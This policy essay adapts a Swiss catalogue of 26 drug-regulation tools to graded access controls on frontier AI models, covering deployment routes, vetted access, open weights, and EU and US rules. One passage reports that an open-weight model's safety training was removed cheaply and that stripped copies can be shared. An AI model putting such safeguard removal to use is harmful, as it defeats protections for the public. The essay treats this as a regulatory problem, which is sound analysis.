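# Graded access controls for frontier AI models, based on the Swiss catalogue of 26 drug regulation tools

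## The Swiss catalogue of 26 tools, and how frontier models reach users

A graded access control is a rule on who may obtain a product, from whom and on what conditions, with settings between free sale and a ban. States have applied such rules to alcohol, tobacco, medicines and gambling for decades. The rules for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available, are much newer, and the companies that sell the models wrote many of them. In June 2024 a Swiss federal commission published a catalogue of 26 regulatory tools that a government can set more or less strictly for any psychoactive product. The catalogue does not mention AI, and the proposal to use it to sort and compare the controls on frontier models comes from outside the commission. Judging that proposal requires knowing what the 26 tools are and how frontier models reach users.

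### The commission and its report

The commission's German name is Eidgenössische Kommission für Fragen zu Sucht und Prävention nichtübertragbarer Krankheiten (EKSN). Its English name, which the report shortens to FCAND, likewise refers to addiction and the prevention of non-communicable diseases. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, appoints its 20 members from medicine, addiction services, social science, law enforcement and neighbouring fields. The commission took its present form in January 2020, when it replaced three separate commissions on alcohol, tobacco and addiction. It can only advise, and although its secretariat is in the Federal Office of Public Health, its opinions are not official positions of the government.

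*Regulating risks* (Schneider, Zobel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the catalogue on the commission's behalf. Christian Schneider, a strategic analyst with the Zurich cantonal police, and Frank Zobel, deputy director of the organisation Addiction Switzerland, led a working group of nine. The group developed the core of the framework in three full-day workshops between December 2022 and April 2023, with an outside facilitator, and had a draft by early summer. According to the German original, *Risiken regulieren* (Schneider, Zobel and colleagues, 2024), the full commission discussed the draft on 15 June and 10 November 2023 and adopted the final text by correspondence in February 2024. It was published that June. The English edition is an unofficial adaptation for readers who do not know Swiss politics, and it differs from the original in a few important places. Both describe Swiss law as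 it stood in mid-2023.

The report is solid as an inventory because it gives an example from Swiss practice for every one of the 26 tools, mostly with the legal provision. Its ratings and recommendations are less well supported. They come from the judgement of a group of experts, and Schneider and colleagues admit that they could not systematically map the evidence on how each tool works in different circumstances.

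The idea behind the catalogue is about twenty years old. The present commission's predecessor, the Swiss Federal Commission for Drug Issues, argued for a single policy on all psychoactive substances, legal or illegal, in its report *psychoaktiv.ch*, published as a book in 2006. Its president, van der Linde (2006), in *Shifting from an illegal-drug policy to a psychoactive substance policy*, described a market in which the state would use controls "ranging from prohibition to legalization". A poster by Lévy (2008), *Evolving from a policy on illegal drugs to a policy on psychoactive*, treated prohibition as one form of regulation. The present commission then compared the laws on alcohol, tobacco and gambling, and Schneider, Zobel and colleagues (2022), in *Die Regulierung psychoaktiver Produkte in der Schweiz*, found that they were an uncoordinated patchwork. For instance, casinos must identify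 and exclude people with a gambling problem, while sellers of alcohol and tobacco have no comparable duty towards problem users, and no comparison of risks explains the difference.

### The 26 tools

The commission uses "psychoactive product" more broadly than "drug", to mean any product or service that alters the mind or can cause dependency. The 16 products it examined therefore include casino games, lotteries, betting, video games and online pornography, as well as heroin and wine. It defines regulation as every measure by which a government tries to influence how visible, available, accessible and attractive a product is. The tools fall into six domains, which roughly follow a product from production to consumption.

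| Domain | No. | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | Production licence, concession or compulsory registration |
| | 2 | Limits on the quantity produced |
| | 3 | Limits on the qualities of the product, such as its ingredients |
| Distribution | 4 | Type of sales outlet, such as pharmacies only |
| | 5 | Sales permit |
| | 6 | Age limit for sale |
| | 7 | Limits on the number and concentration of outlets |
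| | 8 | Regulation of online sales channels |
| | 9 | Limits on hours of sale |
| | 10 | Restrictions on the products offered |
| | 11 | Training requirements for sales staff |
| | 12 | Duty to inform in writing |
| | 13 | Duty to inform verbally |
| | 14 | Educating people with problematic consumption |
| Marketing | 15 | Declaration of ingredients |
| | 16 | Warning labels |
| | 17 | Packaging rules |
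| | 18 | Advertising restrictions |
| Taxation | 19 | Level of taxation |
| | 20 | Use of tax revenue |
| Pricing | 21 | Minimum price |
| | 22 | Fixed price |
| Consumption | 23 | Limits on where people may consume the product |
| | 24 | Limits on the hours at which they may consume it |
| | 25 | Limits tied to an activity, such as driving or working |
| | 26 | Protection of others |

Medicinal cannabis illustrates the first two domains, production and distribution. A company needs a licence to grow it and may grow only as much as it has already contracted to sell (tool 2). Only pharmacies and doctors with the right to dispense medicines may give it to a patient, and only on prescription (tool 4). The most detailed example of a duty to inform (tool 12) comes from gambling. The operator of an online game must show players ways to assess and limit their own gambling, instructions for barring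 themselves from games, and the addresses of counselling services.

Marketing rules are strictest for tobacco, whose packs have had to carry pictorial warnings on the back since January 2010 (tool 16). A state can also grade its taxes finely. A pack of cigarettes cost 9 francs in December 2022, of which 4.61 francs, just over half, was tobacco tax. Another 2.6 centimes went to a prevention fund, which raises about 13 million francs a year that way (tool 20). The tax on spirits is 29 francs per litre of pure alcohol. The rate is four times as high for alcopops, the sweet mixed drinks that appeal to the young.

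Cantonal law in Zurich requires the cheapest drink on a menu to be non-alcoholic. The commission lists this as a minimum-price measure (tool 21). Under the same tool, it lists a maximum stake of 25 francs per game on machines in smaller casinos. This is a ceiling, so the category is evidently broader than its name. As an example of a time restriction on consumption (tool 24), the commission cites the town of Chur, which banned drinking in public places between 12.30 and 7 in the morning from 2008 until 2020.

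The commission stresses that none of this is new law. It proposes that lawmakers consider every tool for every product, whereas until now each product has been regulated according to its own tradition. It calls the settings of all 26 tools for one product that product's regulatory mix. Products with higher risks should have a stricter mix. Products with comparable risks should have comparably strict mixes, though not necessarily the same ones, so a state could restrict one product mainly through price and another mainly through its outlets. Some tools will not fit some products. For example, a duty to inform the buyer verbally (tool 13) presupposes that buyer and seller meet, which may not happen in an online sale. The commission also accepts that a legislature could add tools to the 26.

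### When to regulate, and how strictly

Before any question of strictness comes the question of whether the state should intervene at all. Article 36 of the Swiss constitution allows it to restrict fundamental rights only with a legal basis, for a public interest or to protect the rights of others, and in proportion. From this Schneider and colleagues derive three criteria:

1. The product has a psychoactive effect, carries a risk of dependency, or both.
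2. Using it entails risk. There must be some probability of harm to users, to people around them or to the economy, and science should establish that probability, as far as possible without moral judgements about the product.
3. Regulation is effective and efficient: it can achieve the intended effect, and its benefits justify its costs, including the cost in freedom.

Here, "risk" means the likelihood that harm occurs, and "harmfulness" means that likelihood multiplied by the extent of the harm. The commission leaves politicians to decide how much of either is acceptable. It does say that, at least from the standpoint of health policy, makers and sellers should have to demonstrate that a product is harmless, as they do with medicines, and the people it affects should not have to prove that it is harmful.

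Caffeine is the commission's example of a product that needs no regulation. It is psychoactive and can be addictive, so it meets the first criterion. But coffee does little harm, so it fails the second, and the burden of regulating so small a harm would outweigh the benefit, so it fails the third. Cannabis meets all three criteria. It is psychoactive and can be addictive, smoking it damages the airways, and it impairs driving, which endangers other people. The commission argues that it meets the third criterion because regulation would push back a lucrative and uncontrollable black market.

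That last step shows how the commission applies the third criterion. The German wording requires someone to check and document whether a measure has the intended effect, while under the English wording it is enough that the effect is "at least" plausible. In both editions, the commission accepts plausibility in the cannabis example, so the looser English wording is the better guide to what it actually does.

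Once a product qualifies, six principles guide how the tools are set. People should be free to make an informed choice, which the commission says includes the right to harm oneself. The state should protect health and the young. It should provide safety for consumers, who ought to know what they are taking, and for third parties in traffic or on the street. It should promote prosperity, which includes business interests and a rule that those who burden society pay for it. Measures should be proportionate and comparable across products. They should also follow scientific evidence and be evaluated afterwards.

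These principles conflict, and the commission offers no formula for weighing them. It says a good mix prevents as much harm as possible with the fewest restrictions and side effects, and that in case of doubt health and civil liberties come before economic interests. The German edition is more explicit than the English about one side effect. In discussing prosperity, Schneider and colleagues want the state to prevent *Ausweichkonsum*, in which consumers turn to foreign countries, the internet or the black market when rules at home tighten. The English edition mentions only the loss of capital and tax revenue to illegal markets. Moving from a controlled product to a less controlled one is generally called substitution.

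The commission rated the strictness of each tool for each product on a six-point scale. The ratings are 1 (unregulated by law), 2 (minimal regulation), 3 (light), 4 (substantial), 5 (tight) and 6 (a ban).

Each tool received two ratings, one for the law as it stood and one for the setting the commission would prefer. The first describes the law on paper. If a substance is illegal and half the city sells it, the rating is still 6. The commission then added up the differences to get one number per product:

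score = sum over all tools of (current rating − preferred rating)

If the law on advertising a product stands at 3 and the commission would prefer 5, that tool adds −2 to the total. A negative total means the product needs stricter rules, and a positive total means the rules are already too strict. Readers can follow only part of the calculation because the report prints full profiles for only three products (tobacco, cannabis and lotteries) and, according to minutes of the conference of Swiss city addiction officers (SKBS, 2025), the underlying risk profiles are not public.

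Schneider and colleagues left banned narcotics out of their earlier analysis because a ban makes most of the other instruments inapplicable: an illegal product has no legal age of sale, tax rate or advertising rules. Two years later they put the ban on the same scale as everything else, one step above "tight", while conceding that one can regard it as a class of its own. The step from "tight" (5) to a ban (6) differs in kind from the others, because a ban on the whole product removes the lawful market that the state adjusts at levels up to 5.

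Fifteen products remained after caffeine was dropped, and they fell into three groups. Tobacco, e-cigarettes and alcohol are underregulated, especially in advertising. Cannabis, cocaine, ecstasy, heroin and hallucinogens are overregulated because, in the commission's view, a blanket ban is stricter than their risks justify, benefits criminal networks and deprives the state of tax revenue. The gap between regulation and risk is smaller for the other seven: benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), prescription opioids, casino games, lotteries, betting, video games and online pornography. The captions in the English edition's summary chart are swapped, so the overregulated products appear to need tighter rules. The German chart is correct, and the text of both editions is clear.

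The commission considers heroin overregulated but does not want a free market in it. It wants legal access to all psychoactive products, without incentives to consume them. For cannabis, it would keep only the ban on advertising and replace the other bans with rules. It thinks regulation can have the most effect on distribution, which connects producers to consumers, and it wants online sales regulated much more strictly. It would keep restrictions on consumption minimal and use them mainly to protect vulnerable groups and third parties. Developers of new products would have to show that the risks are limited before selling them.

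Since publication, the commission has mostly explained the framework and argued from it. EKSN's *Jahresbericht 2024*, its annual report, lists presentations to the cantonal addiction officers, the Federal Office of Public Health and a congress on drugs and policing in Liverpool. SKBS noted that the cities' police representatives at a January 2025 meeting unanimously wanted more coherent regulation, though participants also observed that the report mainly concerns federal policy, which cities can influence only by lobbying. The commission has gone further on single products. EKSN's *Jahresbericht 2025* describes a position paper that proposes raising the tax on cigarettes in steps to at least 75 per cent of the retail price, with lower rates for less risky nicotine products. It also describes a response that welcomed the strict advertising rules and non-profit sales model in the government's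 draft law on cannabis products.

The same annual report summarises a study of sports betting. Bettors can now access some bets through a QR code, which combines shop and internet betting, and the commission found that such channels partly bypass existing safeguards and can increase the risk of addiction. A control that a state attaches to one sales channel may miss customers who use another. Controlling access to AI models therefore also requires knowing the channels through which users reach them.

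### How a frontier model reaches a user

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To get an answer from it, someone must load the weights onto specialised chips and run them on the text, images or files a user supplies. Whoever operates the chips is technically able to read requests and answers, keep a log, refuse a customer, and add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers and blocks or redirects them.

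Schneider and colleagues write that the retailer in the Swiss scheme determines "to whom, where and under what conditions" a product passes to the buyer. For AI models, each route to users has a different retailer, and one route may have none.

The most familiar route is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, which a developer offers on its own website or phone app. The user's message goes to computers that the developer owns or rents. Software there adds standing instructions that the user does not see (the system prompt), the model generates a reply, and classifiers may check both the message and the reply. Here the producer and the retailer are the same company. It holds the account, payment details and conversation history, and it can set an age rule, a usage limit or a price for each account separately. It may still know little about the user, sometimes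 no more than an email address and a card number.

Programmers and firms usually use the API, an interface through which other software sends requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The customer registers, receives a secret key that identifies the account, and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Customers write their own standing instructions for the model and can build anything around it that the provider's terms of use allow. The provider can see the content of each request and which key sent it, but usually not who is behind it, because a single key may carry requests from a million people or from one script.

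A third route is through cloud resellers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and also sell access to other companies' models, on services such as Amazon's Bedrock. A bank or hospital that already keeps its data with one of these companies will often buy its AI there too. The cloud company then takes the order, sends the bill and runs the model in its own data centres. Depending on the contract, the developer may see little or nothing of what customers ask. Smaller brokers hold accounts with many providers and resell access to all of them under one API key. Each intermediary adds a point at which customers may or may not be checked.

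Many people use frontier models through apps that someone else has built, without dealing with the developer or a cloud company. The app might be a companion that plays a friend, a tutor for a school, a note-taking tool for doctors or a code editor. Its maker buys access through the API or a cloud service, writes the instructions that give the product its character, and decides who may sign up and what it costs. A request may pass through three companies before it reaches the weights. The developer's terms of use bind the app's maker, whose own terms bind the user. The user may not know which model the app uses, and the maker can switch to another without telling anyone.

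Apps can put the same model in very different deployment contexts (the settings in which people use it). One app might use it to chat with a lonely teenager while another uses it to sort a clinic's invoices. Coding tools and other agents complicate this further because they generate a long series of requests from a single instruction, and perhaps no one reads most of them.

The last route does not involve a provider. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, typically from a public hosting site such as Hugging Face, and run without the developer's involvement. The developer then cannot see requests, suspend an account or recall the file. The download includes any safeguards trained into the weights, but a user with some skill can retrain the model to weaken or remove them. Classifiers that a provider would run alongside the model are absent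 unless the user installs them.

This is slightly less true of the largest open-weight models, which need hardware that few households own. Many people therefore use a hosting company, which runs the weights and offers its own API. The host can check customers and filter requests like any other retailer. However, the developer may have had no say in choosing the host, and a customer whom one host turns away can try another or rent chips and run the model themselves.

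On every route where someone other than the user runs the model, the operator can offer more than one access tier, each defined by who may use it and which safeguards apply. For example, a provider can give the general public a model with strict classifiers and give security researchers the same model with looser ones, after checking who they are and what they want it for. This is vetted access, which companies call trusted access. A developer can also keep its strongest model off every route and use it only internally. A licence for downloaded weights can set similar conditions, but users run the model without an operator who could enforce them.

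## Whether controls on drugs can be carried over to AI models

Every tool in the Swiss catalogue was already in use on some psychoactive product when Schneider and colleagues listed it, so they never had to argue that such tools could work at all. Anyone who wants to use the catalogue for frontier models does have to argue it. Set out in premises, the argument is this:

1. Risk differs between products, users and settings, so one rule for all of them is wrong.
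2. Somewhere between the maker and the user there is a point of supply at which someone can apply controls.
3. Whoever applies the controls can set them by degrees, and reset them if they prove too strict or too loose.
4. Enough evidence exists about the effects of the controls to choose between them.

Whoever controls access to a model should therefore match a graded mix of tools to the model's risk, instead of choosing between free release and a ban.

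Premise 1 gives a reason to want graded controls, premises 2 and 3 imply that they are feasible, and premise 4 provides a basis for choosing among them. But the conclusion does not quite follow, because the evidence in premise 4 comes from drugs. The argument also needs the assumption that AI models cause harm in roughly the way drugs do, and most of its problems come from that assumption.

### Differences in risk (premise 1)

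A model that can find exploitable flaws in banking software is riskier than one that corrects spelling, but it is hard to say what the regulator should rate. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether frontier models could go through something like the approval process that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. That process depends on an identifiable unit, the molecule, which stays the same from one patient to the next, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But a customer can fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) or build it into software that lets it act on its own, and either change may alter what it can do. A regulator may then learn little about one version from evidence about the previous one, and has no stable unit to which it can assign a strictness rating.

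This seems a valid objection to rating models by name, but not to grading controls by risk. If risk shifts with every modification and setting, a single rule for all models is even harder to defend. The regulator just has to rate the model together with its setting and the people who can access it.

Two proposals from 2026 judge AI systems by how they will be used as well as by what they can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, assesses a release on four dimensions: where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it could do at worst, and how much damage society could absorb. The same model may therefore be acceptable in one place or year and unacceptable in another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts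 systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. It uses four scales: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field of use, and declared purpose together with safety record. A system gets the highest tier that any one scale indicates, so a developer cannot get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it a tutor.

Under that rule, however, a frontier model that only sorts a clinic's invoices lands in the top tier, which Toh and Jain reserve for vetted organisations and purposes. So do the frontier chatbots that anyone can sign up for today. If the setting can only raise a tier, the scheme rules out the reductions that premise 1 was also supposed to justify.

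### A point of supply (premise 2)

For most AI use, a company runs the model and could refuse to. Open-weight models are a large exception, since the developer has no control over downloaded copies and removing their safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under 200 dollars' worth of computing. Ordinary users do not need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everybody.

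Drug controls are still useful even though some people, as Carpenter and Ezell mention, grow their own cannabis outside the regulated market. But a home grower supplies only a few friends, while anyone with the necessary hardware can run a model once its file has been uploaded.

Publishing a model's weights is itself a decision to supply it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, describe how the company released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. The company then offered broader access and an API, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Carpenter and Ezell also see an earlier opportunity for control, during training. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies providing it may be able to detect the work, even if the developer reports nothing.

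So premise 2 holds for any model until its weights are public. After that, it holds only where people use the model through a hosting company. One developer's restraint also achieves less if users can switch to a comparable model that another developer has released.

### Adjustable settings (premise 3)

A government can raise a tobacco tax the year after setting it too low, but a developer cannot take back weights it published too early. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need a wider margin of safety, and that a capability tolerable in a hosted model may already be too dangerous in a downloadable one.

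Graded controls can include one irreversible step, publishing a model's weights, as long as it comes last. Tse and colleagues propose three zones of risk. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The yellow zone between them contains the graded options, such as giving access to vetted researchers and auditors, or hosting the model through an API while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights.

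*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) covers a similar range for models with advanced cybersecurity skills, but it also includes promoting access. At the open end, the developer offers early-access programmes and financial incentives to people who defend computer systems. Further along the range, the developer checks each prospective user against strict criteria. The commission's definition of regulation includes subsidies for things the state wants to encourage, but its strictness scale starts at 1, for no regulation, so a version for AI would need to add a value for encouragement.

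Limits also have to be reset as the product changes. Vodka is much the same drink it was in 1980, so a tax on it still applies to the same product. Some AI laws identify risky models by the amount of computing used in training, but Toh and Jain note that the link between that amount and capability drifts as algorithms become more efficient. An unchanged threshold may therefore let through more capable models each year. I think this is a stronger argument against fixing the numbers in statute than against grading itself, since a regulator with power to revise them could keep up.

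### Known effects (premise 4)

Schneider and colleagues did not systematically map the evidence for their tools, so support for premise 4 has to come from elsewhere. The best available evidence is on alcohol. Babor, Casswell and colleagues assessed 69 policy options in the third edition of their review, *Alcohol* (2023), and found 53 of them effective. They gave the top rating, "Best Practice", to options that work well, are supported by many studies, reach the people they are meant for and cost relatively little.

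| Type of measure | Effective options | Rated Best Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Price and tax | 4 of 5 | Taxes that make alcohol less affordable |
| Availability | 12 of 15 | Limits on hours and places of sale; minimum purchase age; state monopolies run for public welfare |
| Marketing | 2 of 3 | A complete ban |
| Education and persuasion | 8 of 12 | None |
| Drink-driving | 13 of 15 | Low alcohol limits for young drivers; intensive breath testing; intensive supervision programmes |
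| Drinking environment | 7 of 12 | None |
| Treatment | 7 of 7 | None |

Taxes have the strongest research support. Minimum prices, limits on the density of outlets, rationing and permits for individual drinkers rank one step lower, as "Good Practices". All seven forms of treatment help, but they reach too few people to have much effect overall. Programmes that only give information and the alcohol industry's voluntary marketing codes rank near the bottom. The finding on voluntary codes concerns advertising, and it would be a stretch to apply it to the access rules AI companies write for themselves, though the conflict of interest is similar.

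Some ratings have stronger evidence behind them than others. Hardly any country has tried a complete ban on alcohol marketing, so its top rating is based on studies of exposure to advertising and on experience with tobacco. Ratings also change with new research. *Ratings of Policy-Relevant Strategies and Interventions*, an older table on the National Academies' site, still has a question mark for the effectiveness of minimum prices.

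For alcohol, then, premise 4 is fairly well supported. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators have comparable information. Drug regulators know many of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. With frontier models, some harms have no known probability, and there may be others that no one has thought of. Testers tend to look for what they can imagine. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

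Carpenter and Ezell answer their own objection by arguing that regulators learn. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove therapeutic drugs from the market but not stop them from reaching it. US law added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Schneider and colleagues take a similar view when they recommend pilot projects for drugs that are now illegal. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that gradual learning is poorly suited to the most severe risks, because society may not recover from the first mistake. Premise 4 could come true for AI harms that are frequent and limited in size, but waiting for evidence is risky when the harms are rare and very large.

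### Many drinkers and few attackers

The high rating of taxes and sales hours depends on how alcohol harm is spread across drinkers. According to an influential 1975 study, which Babor and colleagues take as their starting point, the more a society drinks on average, the more alcohol problems it has. Their most striking case is Russia, where consumption per head and life expectancy had a correlation of −0.91 between 1980 and 2017, so one generally rose as the other fell. Economic upheaval affected both, and the correlation alone cannot show how much of the change was due to policy.

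The average matters because people who are not dependent on alcohol can account for most of the harm from drinking. *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues, 2019) analysed the answers of 4,338 drinkers about eight harms from their own drinking in the past year, including money trouble, fights and accidents. Dependent drinkers fared much worse individually, with about 72 per cent reporting harm to their finances, against 5 per cent of low-risk drinkers. But they were only 6.9 per cent of drinkers and accounted for 27.4 per cent of the harms. The rest came from the much larger group who were not dependent, a pattern known as the prevention paradox. The survey scored any harm that happened more than once as two, which probably understates dependent drinkers' share, but their count of harms would have to be about 2.6 times as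 high for them to account for half.

Alcohol does more harm to others than to its users, so drugs do not always differ from AI misuse in whom they harm. In *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), a panel of experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Heroin got 34 points for harm to users and 21 for harm to others, while alcohol got 46 for harm to others, out of its total of 72 as given by ChemistryViews. These scores are judgements, and agreement between panels supports them less than it appears to. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* reports that one senior author took part in all five of the earlier rankings it compares.

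A more important difference is how many users cause the harm. Drunk drivers also hurt strangers, but many drivers each do limited damage, and there tend to be fewer of them when a population drinks less. A single user of a capable enough model might disable a hospital network or get help with a biological weapon, and that risk depends little on how much everyone else uses the model. Dependence on an AI companion is closer to drinking, since much of the harm falls on the user and plausibly grows with hours of use.

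The Swiss tools work in two ways. Taxes, minimum prices, opening hours and limits on the number of outlets lower total use by making the product more expensive or less convenient for everyone. Permits, age limits and product restrictions screen out particular sellers, buyers or versions of the product. Most of the tools that still allow sales do not depend on the buyer's intentions. The age limit is the only one of the 26 that screens buyers by definition, although some others do so in particular cases, as when a pharmacy asks for a prescription or a bar refuses someone who is drunk. The catalogue has no separate tool for a permit held by the buyer, which a dangerous capability would seem to require.

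Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 10 are malicious. A price rise that drives away 10 per cent of each group loses about a million honest users and leaves 9 malicious ones. Even this overstates the effect on malicious users, because someone who expects a large ransom will hardly be put off by a higher subscription fee.

Now suppose the provider screens its users instead, catching 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly refusing 1 per cent of the honest ones:

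malicious users left = 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5 on average

honest users refused = 9,999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Screening does far better on both counts, but it can still miss malicious users. If the provider catches or misses each one independently, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If each tries three providers with equally good and independent screens, about 1.4 of the 10 will get in somewhere, on average. Only about one in 10,500 of the people refused is malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is malicious.

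The provider can reduce wrongful refusals by screening only the people who ask for dangerous capabilities. If only 2 per cent of honest users ever want those capabilities, the provider would wrongly refuse about 2,000 of them instead of 100,000, and would catch as many malicious users as before. Vetted access programmes rely on this reasoning.

Screening out high-risk users can leave most of the harm in place when harm is widespread. In the Irish survey, 72.6 per cent of the harms would have remained even if a perfect screen had kept every dependent drinker away from alcohol.

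### The three criteria, rewritten for AI

The commission's tests for whether to regulate a product at all can now take a form that suits AI models:

1. The model has a dangerous capability, carries a risk of dependence, or both.
2. Access to it entails risk beyond what other available models and tools already allow.
3. Controls on access are effective and efficient. It is at least plausible that they reduce the risk, even after some users switch to uncontrolled models, and the benefits justify the costs, including the cost to honest users whom the provider refuses.

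In the first criterion, "dangerous capability" replaces "psychoactive effect". Many drugs are both mind-altering and addictive, but AI models often pose only one of the two corresponding risks, dangerous capability or dependence. A companion app built on a modest model may foster dependence without being able to help an attacker, while a protein-design model may be dangerous without fostering dependence. The app mainly needs tools that limit use, and the protein model mainly needs tools that screen. How to measure capability also depends on how the model is released. Tse and colleagues would assess a hosted model with its safeguards in place, but an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining.

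The second criterion keeps the commission's requirement of risk but measures what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls marginal risk, the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond that from existing models and other technologies. Drug law does not use this measure. No state exempts a new brand of cigarettes on the grounds that it adds almost nothing to the risks already on the market. The measure makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because refusing an attacker something freely available elsewhere protects nobody. It should count for much less when the risk is dependence, as it is with cigarettes.

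A known flaw of marginal risk is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before (again an invented figure), each step would look minor, but the total risk would rise by 63 per cent. A regulator could guard against this by also comparing each model's risk with the level at a fixed date.

The third criterion must take account of benefits, as the commission does when it acknowledges that people use drugs for pleasure, company and relief. Some of the benefit of frontier models is protection from the same harm that the controls are meant to prevent. A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who has to repair it, and wrongly refusing that person leaves the system less secure.

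Toh and Jain would let anyone use a small teaching model anonymously. Such a model is the equivalent of caffeine, since it meets neither of the first two criteria and needs no control. A hosted frontier model meets both if it can break into well-defended networks and no downloadable model can, and screening its users could plausibly reduce the risk. If a downloadable model later matches it, the risk measured from a fixed date will be just as high, but the third criterion may fail, because controls on the hosted model would no longer keep the capability from anyone able to run the downloadable one.

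## Licensing developers and restricting what a model will do

The first three tools in the Swiss catalogue apply to whoever makes a product. A state can require a licence (tool 1), cap the quantity (tool 2) or set rules for the contents (tool 3). The catalogue classes tool 10, restrictions on the products offered, as a distribution tool. This section groups it with the other three because the company that trains a frontier model usually also sells it, and can decide how much of the model's ability each customer gets.

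### Registration, testing and licences

Tool 1 covers arrangements that vary widely in strictness. A registered maker has told the state that it exists and what it makes. A licensed maker, such as a Swiss spirit distillery, may not start until the state agrees. For medicines, the state checks both the company and the product. The manufacturer needs a licence, and each medicine needs its own authorisation, for which the applicant submits test results. Testing alone is a weaker control, since a state can test a product without having the power to stop its sale.

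For frontier models, the EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to registration. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such risk, though its provider may argue that it is an exception. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

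The provider does not need prior permission, but the Commission can demand that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act as adopted the power to fine followed a year later.

### The American framework

The United States began with voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers who joined the framework would give the government access to a covered model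 for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they would choose together with the government. The 30 days therefore come before the first outside release, which may be well before the public one. The administration had earlier considered 90 days, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's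 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit that month. It had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may share a covered model with other governments.

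The administration was already influencing releases. On 12 June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended both until the end of the month. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI also objected to such a process as a long-term default. The government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

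The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same view. Their agreement is more persuasive because these organisations agree on little else, but they are all interpreting the same two episodes. The best evidence is that OpenAI publicly said it wanted an open launch, then waited twelve days for approval.

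If this is a licence, it lacks the features applicants need to plan. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get one. The legal basis is also doubtful. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed on a Lawfare podcast why the executive branch has no clear authority to require vetting before release.

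### The case for an approval body

Congress could replace this practice with an approval body like the FDA. The case for one is strongest where a mistake is permanent, as with the publication of a model's weights, because a regulator that can act only after release would be too late. Requiring approval also gives developers more reason to test their models. A company that can sell without evidence has little reason to pay for tests that might delay the sale, particularly if a rival could skip them and reach the market first. If every company must provide evidence before selling, testing no longer puts careful companies at a disadvantage. US law began requiring review of drugs before sale only after a liquid medicine that no one had been required to test for safety killed more than 100 people.

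Schneider and colleagues would also put the burden of proof on the maker, but they would have it demonstrate harmlessness, a standard that does not suit frontier models. No honest developer could call a model that finds software flaws harmless. Drug regulators do not require harmlessness either. They approve morphine, which can kill, on condition that a doctor prescribes it. The equivalent for AI would be to make the developer show that a model's risk is acceptable under the conditions on which it proposes to sell the model.

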